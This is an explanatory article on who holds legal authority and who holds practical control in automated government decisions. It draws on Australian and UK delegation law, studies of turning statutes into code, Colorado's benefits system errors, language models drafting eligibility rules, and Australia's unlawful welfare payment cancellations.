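# Who controls an automated government decision: programmers and operators, or the official the law names?

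## Who must make a government decision, and where does the computer come in?

In automated government decision-making, a computer system makes all or part of a decision that a public body has the legal power to make, or produces output on which an official bases the decision. Such a system is called an "automated decision system". The decisions include whether to grant a visa, how much benefit to pay, and whether to waive interest on a tax debt. Statutes usually give the power to make them to a named office-holder, such as a minister or the secretary who heads a department. That person seldom writes the software and often could not read it. One person can therefore hold the legal power to decide while someone else has de facto control, the practical ability to determine what the system decides.

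Automated government decision-making predates the current interest in artificial intelligence. Justice Melissa Perry of the Federal Court of Australia, in her lecture *iDecide* (2019), dates the first Australian system to 1994, at the Department of Veterans' Affairs. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) reports a desktop review that found 46 Commonwealth Acts authorising automation. Parliament added these provisions one at a time over more than two decades, and they differ from one another. The review counted laws that permit automation, not systems in use. In New South Wales, a 2024 survey for the state Ombudsman found 275 systems in use or planned across state agencies and local councils.

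### Why a decision needs an authorised author

A private person may do anything the law does not forbid, but the state needs a positive legal justification before it acts on anyone's rights or interests. That justification is nearly always a statute, which gives power to a particular person or body rather than to the government at large. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal briefing* (2022) lists the usual recipients: the holder of an existing office, a body that Parliament creates for the purpose, or a person whom a named official appoints or authorises. Whoever receives the power is the authorised decision-maker, and the law presumes that they will exercise it personally. If they abdicate it to someone else, that person's decision is invalid, even if it is sensible.

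Part of the reason is accountability. In his lecture *AI and Public Law*, Lord Sales (2025), a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, warned that improper delegation lets the designated person avoid a responsibility that is properly theirs. Somebody has to answer for the decision in Parliament, give reasons where the law requires them, and defend the decision in judicial review, where a court examines whether it was lawful, not whether it was the best one.

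### Delegation and the Carltona principle

No minister could decide every case in person, so the law has long allowed others to do the work.

Delegation is the formal transfer of a statutory power to another person. It is valid only where the law allows it, usually through an express clause in the Act. The default rule, *delegatus non potest delegare*, is that a person who holds a delegated power may not pass it on. Where a Commonwealth Act permits delegation, the delegate decides on their own judgment and signs in their own name. The person who delegated the power may offer guidelines but, unless the Act provides otherwise, may not direct the delegate's choice or attach conditions to it. That person can also still use the power themselves. Departments usually delegate to positions, such as every officer of a certain grade in a certain branch, and those positions must be identifiable to someone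 who knows the public service.

Software is hard to fit into this scheme. A payment calculator holds no position in a department, and it is designed to follow its makers' instructions.

Under the Carltona principle, officials can make a minister's decisions without the minister transferring the power to them. During the Second World War, an official in a British ministry ordered the requisition of a factory under the Defence (General) Regulations 1939. The owners objected that the power belonged to the minister, who could not pass it on. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal held that no power had been passed on. Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, said that "the decision of such an official is, of course, the decision of the minister". He reasoned that ministers had far too many functions to attend to each in person (there had been thousands of requisitions),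 and that they remained answerable to Parliament for what their officials did, including for giving important work to someone too junior.

In O'Reilly v Commissioners of the State Bank of Victoria (1983), the High Court of Australia applied the Carltona principle to an office-holder who was not a minister. The Commissioner of Taxation could issue notices requiring people to give evidence or produce documents. The Commissioner had delegated this power to Deputy Commissioners, who then authorised ordinary tax office staff to use it on their behalf, with no further delegation. A majority upheld the arrangement. According to the Australian Government Solicitor, Chief Justice Gibbs and Justice Wilson relied on necessity, because the Commissioner and the deputies could not deal personally with millions of assessments, and trying to would reduce tax administration to chaos. It made no difference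 that the Act contained an express power to delegate, or that a notice could harm the person who received it. A tax commissioner does not answer to Parliament in the way a minister does, so O'Reilly rests almost entirely on practical need, whereas Carltona also relied on ministerial responsibility.

Courts sometimes refuse to apply the principle, and the consequences can be severe. In July 1973 a Minister of State, a rank below the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, signed an order interning the Irish republican Gerry Adams. Adams tried to escape twice and was convicted for it in 1975. Decades later, newly released government papers indicated that the Secretary of State had never considered the case personally, according to the case summary in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Appellant) (Northern Ireland)* (2020). The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2020) records that the court unanimously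 held that he had to do so. The order was therefore invalid, and the detention and convictions were unlawful.

The British government thinks the ruling was wrong. In its written statement, *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (UK Parliament, 2025), it said the Secretary of State would have made the same decision on the same material. Even if that is true, the order was still invalid. The government therefore proposed two clauses that would treat such orders as having always been the Secretary of State's own. The legislation has since passed its second reading in the House of Lords (The Irish Times, *Troubles legislation passes second reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment*, 2026).

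Perry thought in 2019 that nobody should assume a computer program can take the place of the official in Carltona, and that authority to use such systems should be express. Sales took the same view in 2025 of both Carltona and statutory powers to delegate, and pointed out that legislators will very often not have had automation in mind when they wrote the powers.

Casale (2021), in *Around the Black Box*, argues for extending the Carltona principle to machine-learned systems. She thinks it suits them better than delegation does, because legal responsibility never leaves the public body. Her aim is to restrict the use of these systems, since Carltona's limits would apply too. A court could ask whether the decision is too serious to hand over, whether the tool is good enough for the task (the closest equivalent to an official's seniority), and whether the minister keeps real oversight. It could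 ask these questions without working out how the model reached its answer. The American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr doubt that judges would equate using an algorithm with delegating to a person, since humans specify the algorithm's goals and it has no interests of its own. Casale replies that their argument fits a fixed set of rules much better than a system that draws its own inferences from data.

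That reply seems right as far as it goes, but Carltona itself raises a problem. Lord Greene was describing ministers who choose experienced officials, and he treated the practice as necessary because public business would otherwise stop. A department does not necessarily need a program just because it is faster or cheaper than staff, although the difference between convenience and necessity may be small for an agency with millions of claims.

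### Deciding, recommending, and settling one element

How much the missing authority matters depends on what the computer does in the particular decision.

Some systems make decisions without an official looking at the case. For example, a person applies online, and the program checks that the conditions are met and issues the grant. Officials may still watch the system as a whole, which Sales describes as having a human "over the loop" rather than in it. In either arrangement, he says, the public body must first ask whether it has the legal power to make decisions this way.

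Other systems recommend a decision, and an official signs it. How much the official contributes varies widely, although the arrangement looks legally safe because the authorised person makes the decision. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of an official who agrees with the computer's recommendation after "no significant analysis of the data", or no analysis at all. It is an open question whether anything beyond the signature is the official's own in that case.

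The law is harder to apply when a system settles one element of a decision and leaves the rest to a person. For example, a program might match a face to a passport photograph, or work out a claimant's income, before an official decides whether to pay. Australian courts generally reserve the word "decision" for something final or operative, so an intermediate conclusion does not usually count as one unless the Act provides for it separately. An element can therefore determine the result without legally being a decision that anyone made. English courts have sometimes been stricter. Casale cites cases in which a duty depended on a prior judgment, such as whether a child was "in need", and the body that owed the duty had to make that judgment itself.

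Automated systems also differ in where their rules come from. In a fixed-rule system, people write the rules in advance, such as "if the applicant is over 18, approve the payment". A machine-learned system derives its rules from patterns in past data. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a payment for charitable purposes, where a program would use earlier applications and their outcomes to infer whether a new one qualifies. Most Commonwealth systems in 2024 were fairly simple fixed-rule systems. The difference matters for tracing control because, in principle, a person chose each fixed rule, while the people behind a learned rule chose the data and the training method, and even they may be unable to explain why a particular applicant failed.

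### One claim and the people behind it

In an invented claim, under a law loosely modelled on Australian social security, a woman who works irregular shifts applies for a payment that shrinks as her fortnightly income rises. Her latest payslip covers three weeks. The Act gives the power to decide her claim to the department's secretary, who has delegated it to certain officers. A fixed-rule system calculates the rate.

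| Who | What they settle | Legal authority over her claim |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Enacts the income test and gives the decision to the secretary | None over the individual case; makes the law that governs it |
| Policy officer | Writes guidance on which income belongs to which fortnight | None; the guidance cannot dictate a delegate's discretion |
| Business analyst | Turns the guidance into a rule: spread each payslip evenly over the days it covers | None |
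| Programmer | Codes the rule, and chooses what happens when a date is missing | None |
| Supplier | Provides the platform, its default settings and its updates | None; has rights and duties under a contract |
| Data-entry operator | Enters the amount and the dates | None over the outcome |
| Delegate | Approves the proposed rate, or never sees the claim if the system is fully automatic | Yes, through a valid delegation from the secretary |
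| Reviewer | Reconsiders the rate; a judge considers only whether it was lawful | Yes, within the limits of the review power, and usually only if she asks |

The analyst's written instructions for how the system should treat each case are called business rules, and they are an intermediate step between the statute and the code. "Programmer" here includes people who configure a system or train a model, because they shape its rules just as people who write code do. Many of them work for the supplier. "Operator" includes anyone who runs the system, enters its data or has access that can start, change or stop its output. The woman does some of this work herself when she fills in an online form.

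Suppose that she worked nearly all her hours in the first of the three weeks. The even spread moves some of that money into a fortnight in which she earned almost nothing, and her payment drops. Whether the Act permits the even spread is a legal question, and the analyst answered it months before she applied. The delegate could in theory have noticed the even spread, but a screen that shows only a proposed rate may not reveal it.

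Treating every choice in this chain as the secretary's would stretch the Carltona principle, even though most of these people work for the secretary. In Carltona and O'Reilly, an official exercised the power over a particular factory or taxpayer in the name of the person who held that power. An analyst who drafts a rule in March has not obviously exercised any power over a claim that arrives in September. The principle also does not easily extend to a contractor's staff, since Lord Greene spoke of responsible officials of the department.

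### Who is the decision-maker?

Perry asked whether a department that "delegates" a decision to an automated system has given the authority to the programmer, the policy maker, the human decision-maker or the computer itself. She doubted that delegation was the right idea, because a delegate is supposed to act independently, and it is not clear that a program can ever act independently of its programmer or the agency that uses it.

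None of Perry's four candidates fits well. The computer produces the result but is not a legal person, so it cannot hold a statutory power or answer for using it. Programmers and policy makers have much of the control but no authority over the claim. The human official has that authority but may have had no part in the case if the system is fully automatic. Many statutes now settle the matter by declaring that the program's output is the minister's or secretary's own decision, which Perry called highly artificial. Where no such clause exists, there may be no decision at all. In Pintarich, a 2018 tax case, the Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter did not record one.

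*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, a 2002 article by the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, had already described how the gap opens. It begins with the front-line official who meets the applicant, called the "street-level bureaucrat" in earlier research. This official has discretion, the power to choose between lawful outcomes after weighing the particular case. Computers first turned that official into someone who fills in screens, with the software prompting each step. In the Dutch systems for student grants and traffic fines, Bovens and Zouridis found that officials had largely disappeared from routine cases and their discretion had moved to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT specialists who convert statutes into decision trees.

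The argument that discretion has moved from front-line officials to system designers is strongest for student grants and traffic fines, which involve many cases and fairly clear rules. It applies less well to decisions about matters such as a person's character, where officials still do much of the weighing. It may also be too simple to say that discretion has moved, because designers exercise it differently. A front-line official could ask a woman with a three-week payslip about her shifts and treat her as an exception, while a designer must decide in advance for everyone with such a payslip.

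## How much do programmers decide when they turn law into code?

Programmers decide whatever the people before them have left open. If the Act, the policy manual and the business rules all specify how to treat a three-week payslip, the programmer has very little to decide. But some questions usually reach the programmer unanswered, and the program will handle those cases somehow even if nobody thought about them, if only by applying a database field's default setting.

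### From statute to business rules to code

Guidance on the Act becomes business rules and then code. Testers then enter made-up cases and compare the results with the answers they expect. Agencies can merge these stages or skip one. *Benefit Eligibility Rules* (2022), a paper from the Beeck Center at Georgetown University, reports that states and local governments in the United States each interpret the same programme rules for their own software. Much of the interpretation and accuracy testing then falls to whoever implements the technology.

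Take an invented rule: a payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $300 a fortnight. As a formula:

cut = 0.5 × (fortnightly income − $300), or zero if income is $300 or less

Suppose a worker receives $1,200 at the end of the first fortnight for 28 days of work spread evenly across that fortnight and the next.

If the program counts income when the worker receives it, all $1,200 falls in the first fortnight. The cut is 0.5 × (1,200 − 300) = $450 in that fortnight and nothing in the second. If the program counts income when the worker earns it, $600 falls in each fortnight, and the cut is 0.5 × (600 − 300) = $150 in each, or $300 in total. For the same work and pay, the worker keeps $150 more under the second method because the $300 allowance applies in both fortnights.

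The word "earned" seems to settle when the money counts, and a court might well agree. But the employer's payroll data may contain only the date of payment, and a programmer who has only that date will be inclined to count the money when it arrives, whatever the Act requires.

Several smaller choices remain even if everyone agrees to count income when earned.

| Choice | One way to code it | Another way |
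|---|---|---|
| Undefined term: $200 of the $1,200 is a travel allowance, and the Act does not define "earned" | Include it: total cut $300 | Exclude it: total cut $200 |
| Rounding: the daily rate is $42.857… | Drop the fraction of a cent: $299.90 | Round to the nearest cent: $300.04 |
| Missing data: the payslip has no start date | Use the payment date instead: $450 | Hold the claim: no payment until someone finds the date |
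| Default value: nobody fills in the field for days covered | Default of 14 days: $450 | Default of 28 days: $300 |
| Order of rules: the worker may also disregard 10% of earnings for work expenses | Take off the 10%, then the $300: $240 | Take off the $300, then the 10%: $270 |

The rounding rule costs or saves this worker 14 cents, or $140,000 across a million such workers. The default value is more troubling. Even if an analyst wrote "count income when earned" and a programmer coded that correctly, a 14-day default still produces the $450 cut that the analyst meant to avoid, perhaps without either of them having considered the default's effect.

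Designing a form involves similar choices. In *Technological Due Process*, the law professor Danielle Citron (2008) describes Florida's online application for public assistance, which in 2005 made applicants pick their status from a short menu. The menu had no option for relatives applying on behalf of a child, although state law entitled them to apply. Applicants could not submit a claim any other way, so eligibility workers could not correct the omission.

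Citron also worries that programmers may leave out a law's exceptions. US law at the time limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions, which referred to still others. A programmer might be tempted to code only the three-month limit.

### What happened when several people coded the same law

A speed limit is about as simple as law gets, because the limit and the car's speed are both numbers and the driver's reasons for speeding don't affect liability. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay and colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate enforcement of a speed limit. As Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains, the speed data came from a sensor in a real car over an hour-long commute. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to find violations and issue mock tickets. The programs issued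 anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes one reason for the spread. A police officer with a speed gun takes a reading and writes a ticket, whereas a sensor produces a continuous stream of readings. The programmers had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence or a run of them counted as one, and whether a longer run was more serious. Legislators had never needed to answer this, because no officer could measure speed that way. Automation can therefore create a gap in a law that previously worked well.

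One group of Shay's programmers received a legally reviewed design specification, and their results still differed, though less. A real agency would presumably notice a system that fined one commuter for every reading, so the full range of results overstates the variation in practice. An error that changes a benefit by a few dollars would be much harder to notice.

One remedy might be to have lawyers do the coding. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (*Encoding legislation*, 2023) asked three legally trained research assistants to independently encode sections of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 in two weekly tasks, with up to 7.5 hours for each. In the coding language they used, the coder defines basic terms, most of them statements that can be true or false, and combines them into if–then rules. The coder must also choose which rule takes priority when two conflict, and the code makes that choice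 explicit.

In the first week the assistants encoded exceptions for fair dealing, such as copying for research or study. On average, any two assistants shared 4.27% of their terms and none of their rules. At the start of the second week they met for two hours to agree on key terms, then went off to encode different sections of the Act. Shared terms rose to 57.64% and shared rules to 1.01%.

These figures measure whether the code matched, not whether it would produce the same legal result. "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two with the same effect. One assistant had a single term for "research or study", while another wrote at least eight, separating research from study and lecturing from teaching. After the researchers tidied up naming, tense and structure, the assistants shared 84.86% of their second-week terms and 38.72% of their rules. Some of the remaining differences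 were in style and others in interpretation, and a similarity score cannot separate the two.

The experiment also cannot show how much the meeting helped, because it had three coders and they coded different sections each week. Its most useful contribution is to distinguish two checks. Technical validation tests whether the code follows the conventions of the coding language, and legal alignment tests whether it matches the meaning that courts would give the statute. Code can pass the technical check and still be wrong in law. Witt and colleagues add that coders cannot resolve every legal difficulty in advance, because some depend on facts that nobody has yet.

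### Adding a lawyer to the team

The usual advice is to pair programmers with lawyers. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Code-ifying the Law* with 19 computer scientists (advanced students or recent graduates) and six law students. Six teams paired a computer scientist with a law student, and the other nine consisted of one or two computer scientists. Each team had up to five hours to turn an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code into a program that would question a debtor and predict whether the section applied.

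The extract lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts from fraud, child support or alimony, and student loans. Courts agree that each debt must be treated separately, since one person may have several. Thirteen of the 15 programs got this structure wrong. One of the nine teams without a law student got it right, as did one of the six teams with one. These numbers are too small to measure what a lawyer adds, but they give no sign that adding one solves the problem.

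Several teams of computer scientists read the extract as letting fraudsters escape their debts by taking out a student loan, and built that reading into their programs. One pair said this didn't seem right but thought the text required it.

The law students generally understood the law, but the outlines and flowcharts they gave the computer scientists often failed to cover people with more than one kind of debt, or did not make clear where a line of questions ended. The computer scientists treated these documents as authoritative. In one team, the law student pointed out that the program jumped to the wrong question. The programmer replied that any problem must be in the outline, and they left the program as it was. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

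That outline is a small version of an agency's business rules. It can be wrong or incomplete, and the programmer may have no way of knowing.

The extract also contained a deliberately vague phrase. Bankruptcy can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", which judges assess case by case. None of the nine teams of only computer scientists recognised the phrase as legally ambiguous. Six passed it on to the user in some form, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one ignored the exception. The law students recognised the ambiguity, and five of the six mixed teams resolved it by making the courts' tests stricter. Many of the law students, for instance, replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line because a number is easier to code. Courts have cancelled loans for people above that line.

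So the people with legal training changed the policy more deliberately than the programmers did. They thought software needed firm categories, and the ones they added put the debtor at a disadvantage.

Afterwards, 15 of the 19 computer scientists, but none of the law students, said they would let court clerks record their program's output as the official outcome of cases. Some of this confidence must come from inexperience, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying their results to large projects with long timelines and professional management. Unlike the rest, the one mixed team that succeeded had a law student who learned enough about the code to write instructions in a programming style, and its two members kept going back over what the law meant.

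### Colorado's 900 wrong rules

Colorado's programmers wrote hundreds of wrong rules, even though the project was large and had professional staff. The state launched the Colorado Benefits Management System in September 2004 to handle food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Programmers employed by two state departments wrote the decision tables, which contain the policy. A private company, EDS, built the engine that applies the tables to each case. County eligibility workers reviewed the system's recommendations and issued the final decisions.

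Citron puts the number of incorrect rules at more than 900 between September 2004 and April 2007, based on the notes that accompanied each correction. One denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another refused it to pregnant women on the ground that they were "not in an approved facility". The system cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, against state law. Not all the errors favoured the state, since the system also gave food stamps to college students who did not work the required 20 hours a week.

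The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong eligibility decisions and benefit calculations in this period. Colorado's error rate for food stamp decisions was about 2.93% before the launch and 7.42% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.48%. The state auditor found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications and 41% of the Medicaid cases it sampled. Citron attributes many of the errors to wrongly coded rules, but the totals also include other mistakes, such as wrong facts about a claimant. Nobody has properly separated the coding errors from the rest. Claimants could not tell them apart either, which Citron considers a serious harm in itself, because a person who does not know whether the rule or the facts were wrong does not know what to challenge.

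A review by the consultancy Deloitte blamed this partly on programmers who misinterpreted policy. Citron acknowledges that a programmer's bias can also distort a rule. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), a later article she wrote with Ryan Calo, concludes that wrong rules in benefit systems came more often from mistakes or inattention.

If that is right, "decide" may be too strong a word for what these programmers did. Probably no one in Colorado considered whether pregnant women should lose Medicaid and concluded that they should. The programmers in practice controlled the result without knowing it, and the eligibility workers who issued the decisions were supposed to check them.

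Corrections came slowly. The *Denver Post* reported the wrongful treatment of cancer patients in May 2005, and the notes record the fix in March 2007. In the meantime, eligibility workers entered fictitious data to get around the system's errors. In 2008 Colorado repaid $9.4 million to the US Department of Agriculture for errors in processing food benefits, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026).

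Some problems have lasted. The advocacy paper *Reform the CBMS* (2025) blames the system's programming for wrongful terminations of Medicaid after pandemic-era protections ended. The paper argues that many people lost coverage because the system did not register documents they had sent in.

### When a language model writes the rules

Language models can now do the programmer's part of this work. In the Beeck Center's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), Georgetown researchers ran four experiments on food assistance and Medicaid policies from seven American states. They asked the chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini and the model GPT-4o about eligibility, then asked GPT-4o similar questions with a policy document provided. They also had models write eligibility rules in a fixed template, with and without policy documents, and generate software code.

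The web edition of Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* concludes that models can extract usable rules when they have the policy documents and a well-made template. The models did better when the prompt was detailed and the policy logic was simple. The chatbots gave mixed results and often sounded confident when they were wrong. The researchers recommend that people review all model output.

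The models in these experiments are far behind current ones, so the results are a poor guide to how many mistakes a model would make today. The finding about detailed prompts may hold up longer, because somebody has already made many of the choices in a detailed prompt. If a prompt does not specify how to treat a 28-day payslip, the model has to choose whether to count the income when it was received or when it was earned. A better model may choose more sensibly, or ask, but it cannot find the answer in the Act if the Act does not contain one.

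When a model writes the code, the staff who chose the policy documents, wrote the prompt and template, and accepted the code take over most of the programmer's role, whatever their job titles. The company that trained the model influences how it fills gaps, but probably never considered this benefit. If the person who accepts the code can recognise and reject a wrong rule, they control the result to a large degree. If they only check that the program runs, the model's choices stand wherever nobody specified what it should do. The participants in the bankruptcy experiment failed to notice the errors in programs they had written themselves, and there is no reason to expect people to do better with code they did not write.

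This all assumes that the model produces code, which people can read and test before it affects any claimant. But Ho, Martin and colleagues report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that one American state agency claims its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If the claim is accurate, there may be no written rule for a lawyer to approve, and officials would have to judge the system by its results. The nearest equivalent to a programmer would be whoever chose its training material and decided that its answers were good enough.

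### Is code better than thousands of separate officials?

Comparing code only with a correct reading of the Act is a little unfair, because without the program officials would fill the gaps themselves, each in their own way. Citron, who is no enthusiast for automation, cites research by Evelyn Brodkin on front-line welfare staff who make new policy when the official policy is ambiguous or contradicts itself. The rules these staff make don't go through a public process either. Two workers with identical payslips could lose $300 and $450 because they went to different offices, and neither would find out.

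A program at least applies the same rule to both of them, and the rule exists in writing. In Colorado, Citron could count the wrong rules and describe many of them because the state documented each correction. No such list exists for the habits of individual caseworkers. A single correction to a wrong rule in a program also fixes it for every later claim.

*Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes a more encouraging example, M++, a language designed to express the provisions of the French tax code. The code is meant to follow the law clause by clause, so that a reader can match each piece to the text it implements. The language also makes it easier to prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Such a proof cannot show that the specification states the law correctly, but a lawyer can check that more easily when the code follows the structure of the law.

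The argument for code therefore has some force, but consistency is only a benefit if the rule is right. A caseworker who misunderstood the Medicaid rules for pregnant women would have harmed the women in one office, whereas the coded rule applied across Colorado. Code also doesn't guarantee that rules will be visible. Citron points out that the invalid rules might well have stayed hidden if the failure had been less catastrophic. How much an agency benefits from code depends on how it approves, tests and publishes its rules.

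Legal sign-off is of little use if the lawyer approves only the business rules. In the bankruptcy experiment, errors arose in turning the lawyer's outline into code, and sometimes in the outline itself. The lawyer needs to see what the program does with actual cases, including awkward ones like a debtor with three kinds of debt or a payslip with no start date. Even then, the approval is an opinion, since only a court can settle what the Act means.

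Testing has a similar weakness. To test the 28-day payslip, someone must write down the correct cut in advance. If the programmer supplies that figure from the same reading of the Act that went into the code, the program will pass even if that reading is wrong. Someone who works from the Act without seeing the code would either confirm the $300 or reveal the disagreement. This independent check isn't technically difficult, but it costs money, and Escher and colleagues cite research showing that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to keep their bids low.

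Publishing the rules lets people with a reason to look for mistakes, such as claimants' lawyers and welfare groups, check them. Citron objected to Colorado's system partly on constitutional grounds, because the programmers' wrong rules changed federal and state policy without the public input that the law required. Most claimants would get more from a plain statement of the business rules, with worked examples and the section of the Act behind each one, than from the source code, which would help a few specialists. The Colorado General Assembly has since provided for the state to replace its benefits technology with components built on "published, open standards", as part of a redesign due by July 2028. Open standards should make the components easier to replace, but they do not by themselves make the eligibility rules public.

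Approval also has to continue after launch. Each correction in Colorado was a change to the rules, made by the same kind of process that had produced the errors. Parliament can also amend an Act while the old code keeps running, as happened with Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which automates penalties for jobseekers. If an agency wants its authorised decision-maker to be responsible for the $300 or the $450, that person, or a delegate who understands the question, would need to approve the figure before the system first uses it and again whenever the Act or the software changes.

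## Can the authorised official still change what the system does?

Approving the rules before launch gives an official some control over a system. A harder test of that control is whether the official can change the result when the rules later handle a case badly.

Suppose the proposed rate in the payslip example is wrong. The screen may let the delegate accept the rate but not enter another. The department may forbid staff to change computed rates, even those they think are wrong. Or the delegate may be free to change the rate but trust the computer too much to look closely. In each case the delegate still holds the statutory power and is recorded as the decision-maker. The remedies differ, though. Adding a way to enter another rate would help in the first case, but not if the delegate always accepts the computer's answer.

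### When "must" became "may"

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in July 2018, penalises people on income support who miss appointments, job interviews and other compulsory tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and owns the computer system. Officers of Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decide on the heavier penalties under delegation. A person enters the "Penalty Zone" after collecting enough demerit points and being found capable of meeting the requirements in two checks. A first failure in the zone costs one week's payment, a second costs two, and a third ends the payment, so the person must wait four weeks and reapply. Four weeks' payment was worth about $1,430 to a job seeker with a partner at 2025 rates.

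Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 governs these penalties. Until April 2022, it said that the Secretary "must" reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. An officer therefore had to decide whether the latest excuse was reasonable. If it wasn't, the officer recorded the failure and the computer cancelled the payment automatically. This design was defensible because the officer had nothing else to decide under the law.

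On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may", which gave officers discretion. Even when a person had no reasonable excuse, officers now had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. The memorandum explaining the bill to Parliament said a penalty might have "no practical effect" or be inappropriate for other reasons. It gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

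Nobody changed the software, and according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the system went on cancelling payments as soon as an officer recorded a failure. Officers did not consider the new question themselves. An officer who thought cancellation too harsh could have avoided it only by accepting an excuse they found unreasonable or by not recording the failure.

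DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* reports that 964 people lost their payments a total of 985 times between the amendment and 4 July 2024, when the Secretary paused these cancellations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful, even though section 6A of the same Act treats a computer program's decision as the Secretary's own.

The case is awkward for anyone who wants "a human in the loop" because an officer did look at each failure and make a real decision about the excuse. But the officer then had no chance to decide on the cancellation, and the program did not weigh the person's circumstances either. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guidance, courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion personally, but that hardly matters here because neither a person nor a machine exercised this one.

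### How two teams missed it

DEWR's policy team knew how the system worked and its legal team knew what the amendment said, but apparently neither checked what the other knew. The policy team told the Commonwealth Ombudsman it had thought the lawyers understood the automation and the practical effect of the new wording. The lawyers thought the new section was "never designed to support automation of decisions", and had assumed the policy team understood the amendment's implications.

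Services Australia nearly caught the problem. In April 2021 DEWR sent it a draft of the bill, saying that the change would provide more flexibility and that DEWR did not want to change how policies or processes operated. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met on 27 April. DEWR wrote in an email afterwards that it understood nobody had identified any effects on Services Australia, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no further objection in the files. The government introduced the bill a month later.

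Parliament enacted a broad discretion, and a department cannot narrow it just because it intended a smaller change. DEWR did have a reason for thinking that nothing needed to change, because staff had already been restoring payments quickly when someone gave a good excuse shortly after a cancellation, and the amendment was partly meant to give that practice a better legal footing. The explanatory memorandum also said that DEWR did not expect processes to change.

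Testing didn't reveal the error because DEWR tested the software against its business rules, and the software followed the rule to cancel. Services Australia had a quality check for decisions without support in legislation, but it was based on the assumption that automatic cancellation was lawful. To find the error, someone would have had to compare the amended section with the software and ask where the officer was supposed to make the choice.

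Outside lawyers finally raised the issue in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. The Secretary paused the cancellations in July, nearly ten months after the first warning. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, but thought that the March draft gave it enough to act on and that by waiting it passed the risk to job seekers. This part of the failure had little to do with software, since by March at the latest senior officials had good reason to think the system was acting unlawfully, and they let it continue for about four more months.

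### The pause that did not stop the system

Stopping is about the simplest change an official can ask a system to make. On 24 September 2024 a DEWR delegate paused a different kind of cancellation, which section 42AM applies to people who fail to get back in touch with employment services within four weeks. The system still cancelled the payments of 45 more people after the pause.

DEWR blamed errors in its internal processes and introduced daily manual checks. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (June 2025), which reviewed the whole framework, treated the episode as a sign that DEWR could not fully carry out its own decisions. Its most urgent recommendation was for DEWR to stop its system from sending cancellations to Services Australia's computers when the Secretary or a delegate had paused them.

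Deloitte found no evidence that anyone had built in a step for discretion or later disabled one. It also could not trace the business rules back to the tests in the Act. Years of hard-coded fixes had left thousands of lines of duplicate or conflicting code, so any change required manual work across several databases and risked breaking something else.

An official in charge of a system like DEWR's may be able to order a change and still not know what it will do. In April 2020, DEWR's IT staff found an error that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. DEWR found a related error in June 2021, but did not release fixes until August and September 2023. The two errors had affected 1,165 people, and the fixes created a new fault that wrongly penalised 73 more.

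Deloitte also argued that the system's detected error rate, which it put below 0.01%, did not justify suspending the whole framework. It compared this with 5% to 6.5% for people processing data by hand. The comparison is weak, partly because Deloitte counted the 1,326 people affected by IT defects but left out the 964 whose payments the system cancelled without anyone exercising discretion. Dividing 1,326 by the monthly caseload of about 640,000 gives 0.2%, so the lower figure must count every monthly case over five years, including the many with no penalty. The human error rates come largely from research on spreadsheets. The missing discretion was a fault in the process itself, and it seems to have affected every cancellation under section 42AF(2).

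Deloitte had no access to live system data and gave no legal opinion. After media reports of inaccurate citations, Deloitte (2025) wrote to DEWR's Secretary to apologise for the quality of its final report, and issued corrected versions. But its finding that discretion was missing agrees with the Ombudsman's, which rests on separate evidence from the two agencies.

### What has happened since

DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* records that the department had paused every payment reduction and cancellation under the framework by October 2025. Cancellations under section 42AM and suspensions for people who refuse suitable work resumed on 26 October 2026. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that DEWR pointed to "necessary IT changes" and better guidance and training.

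Welfare groups object that DEWR has not shown how the new processes prevent unlawful decisions. The problem could extend well beyond the 985 cancellations under section 42AF(2). The Antipoverty Centre (2026) reports in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully operated* that the reinstated rules ended more than 80,000 payments in a single year before the pause. DEWR replies that many of these people may have lost nothing, because a large majority of those who did not get back in touch reported having a job three months later. That may well be true of most of them, but it doesn't help the rest, and an unlawful cancellation is still unlawful if the person later finds a job.

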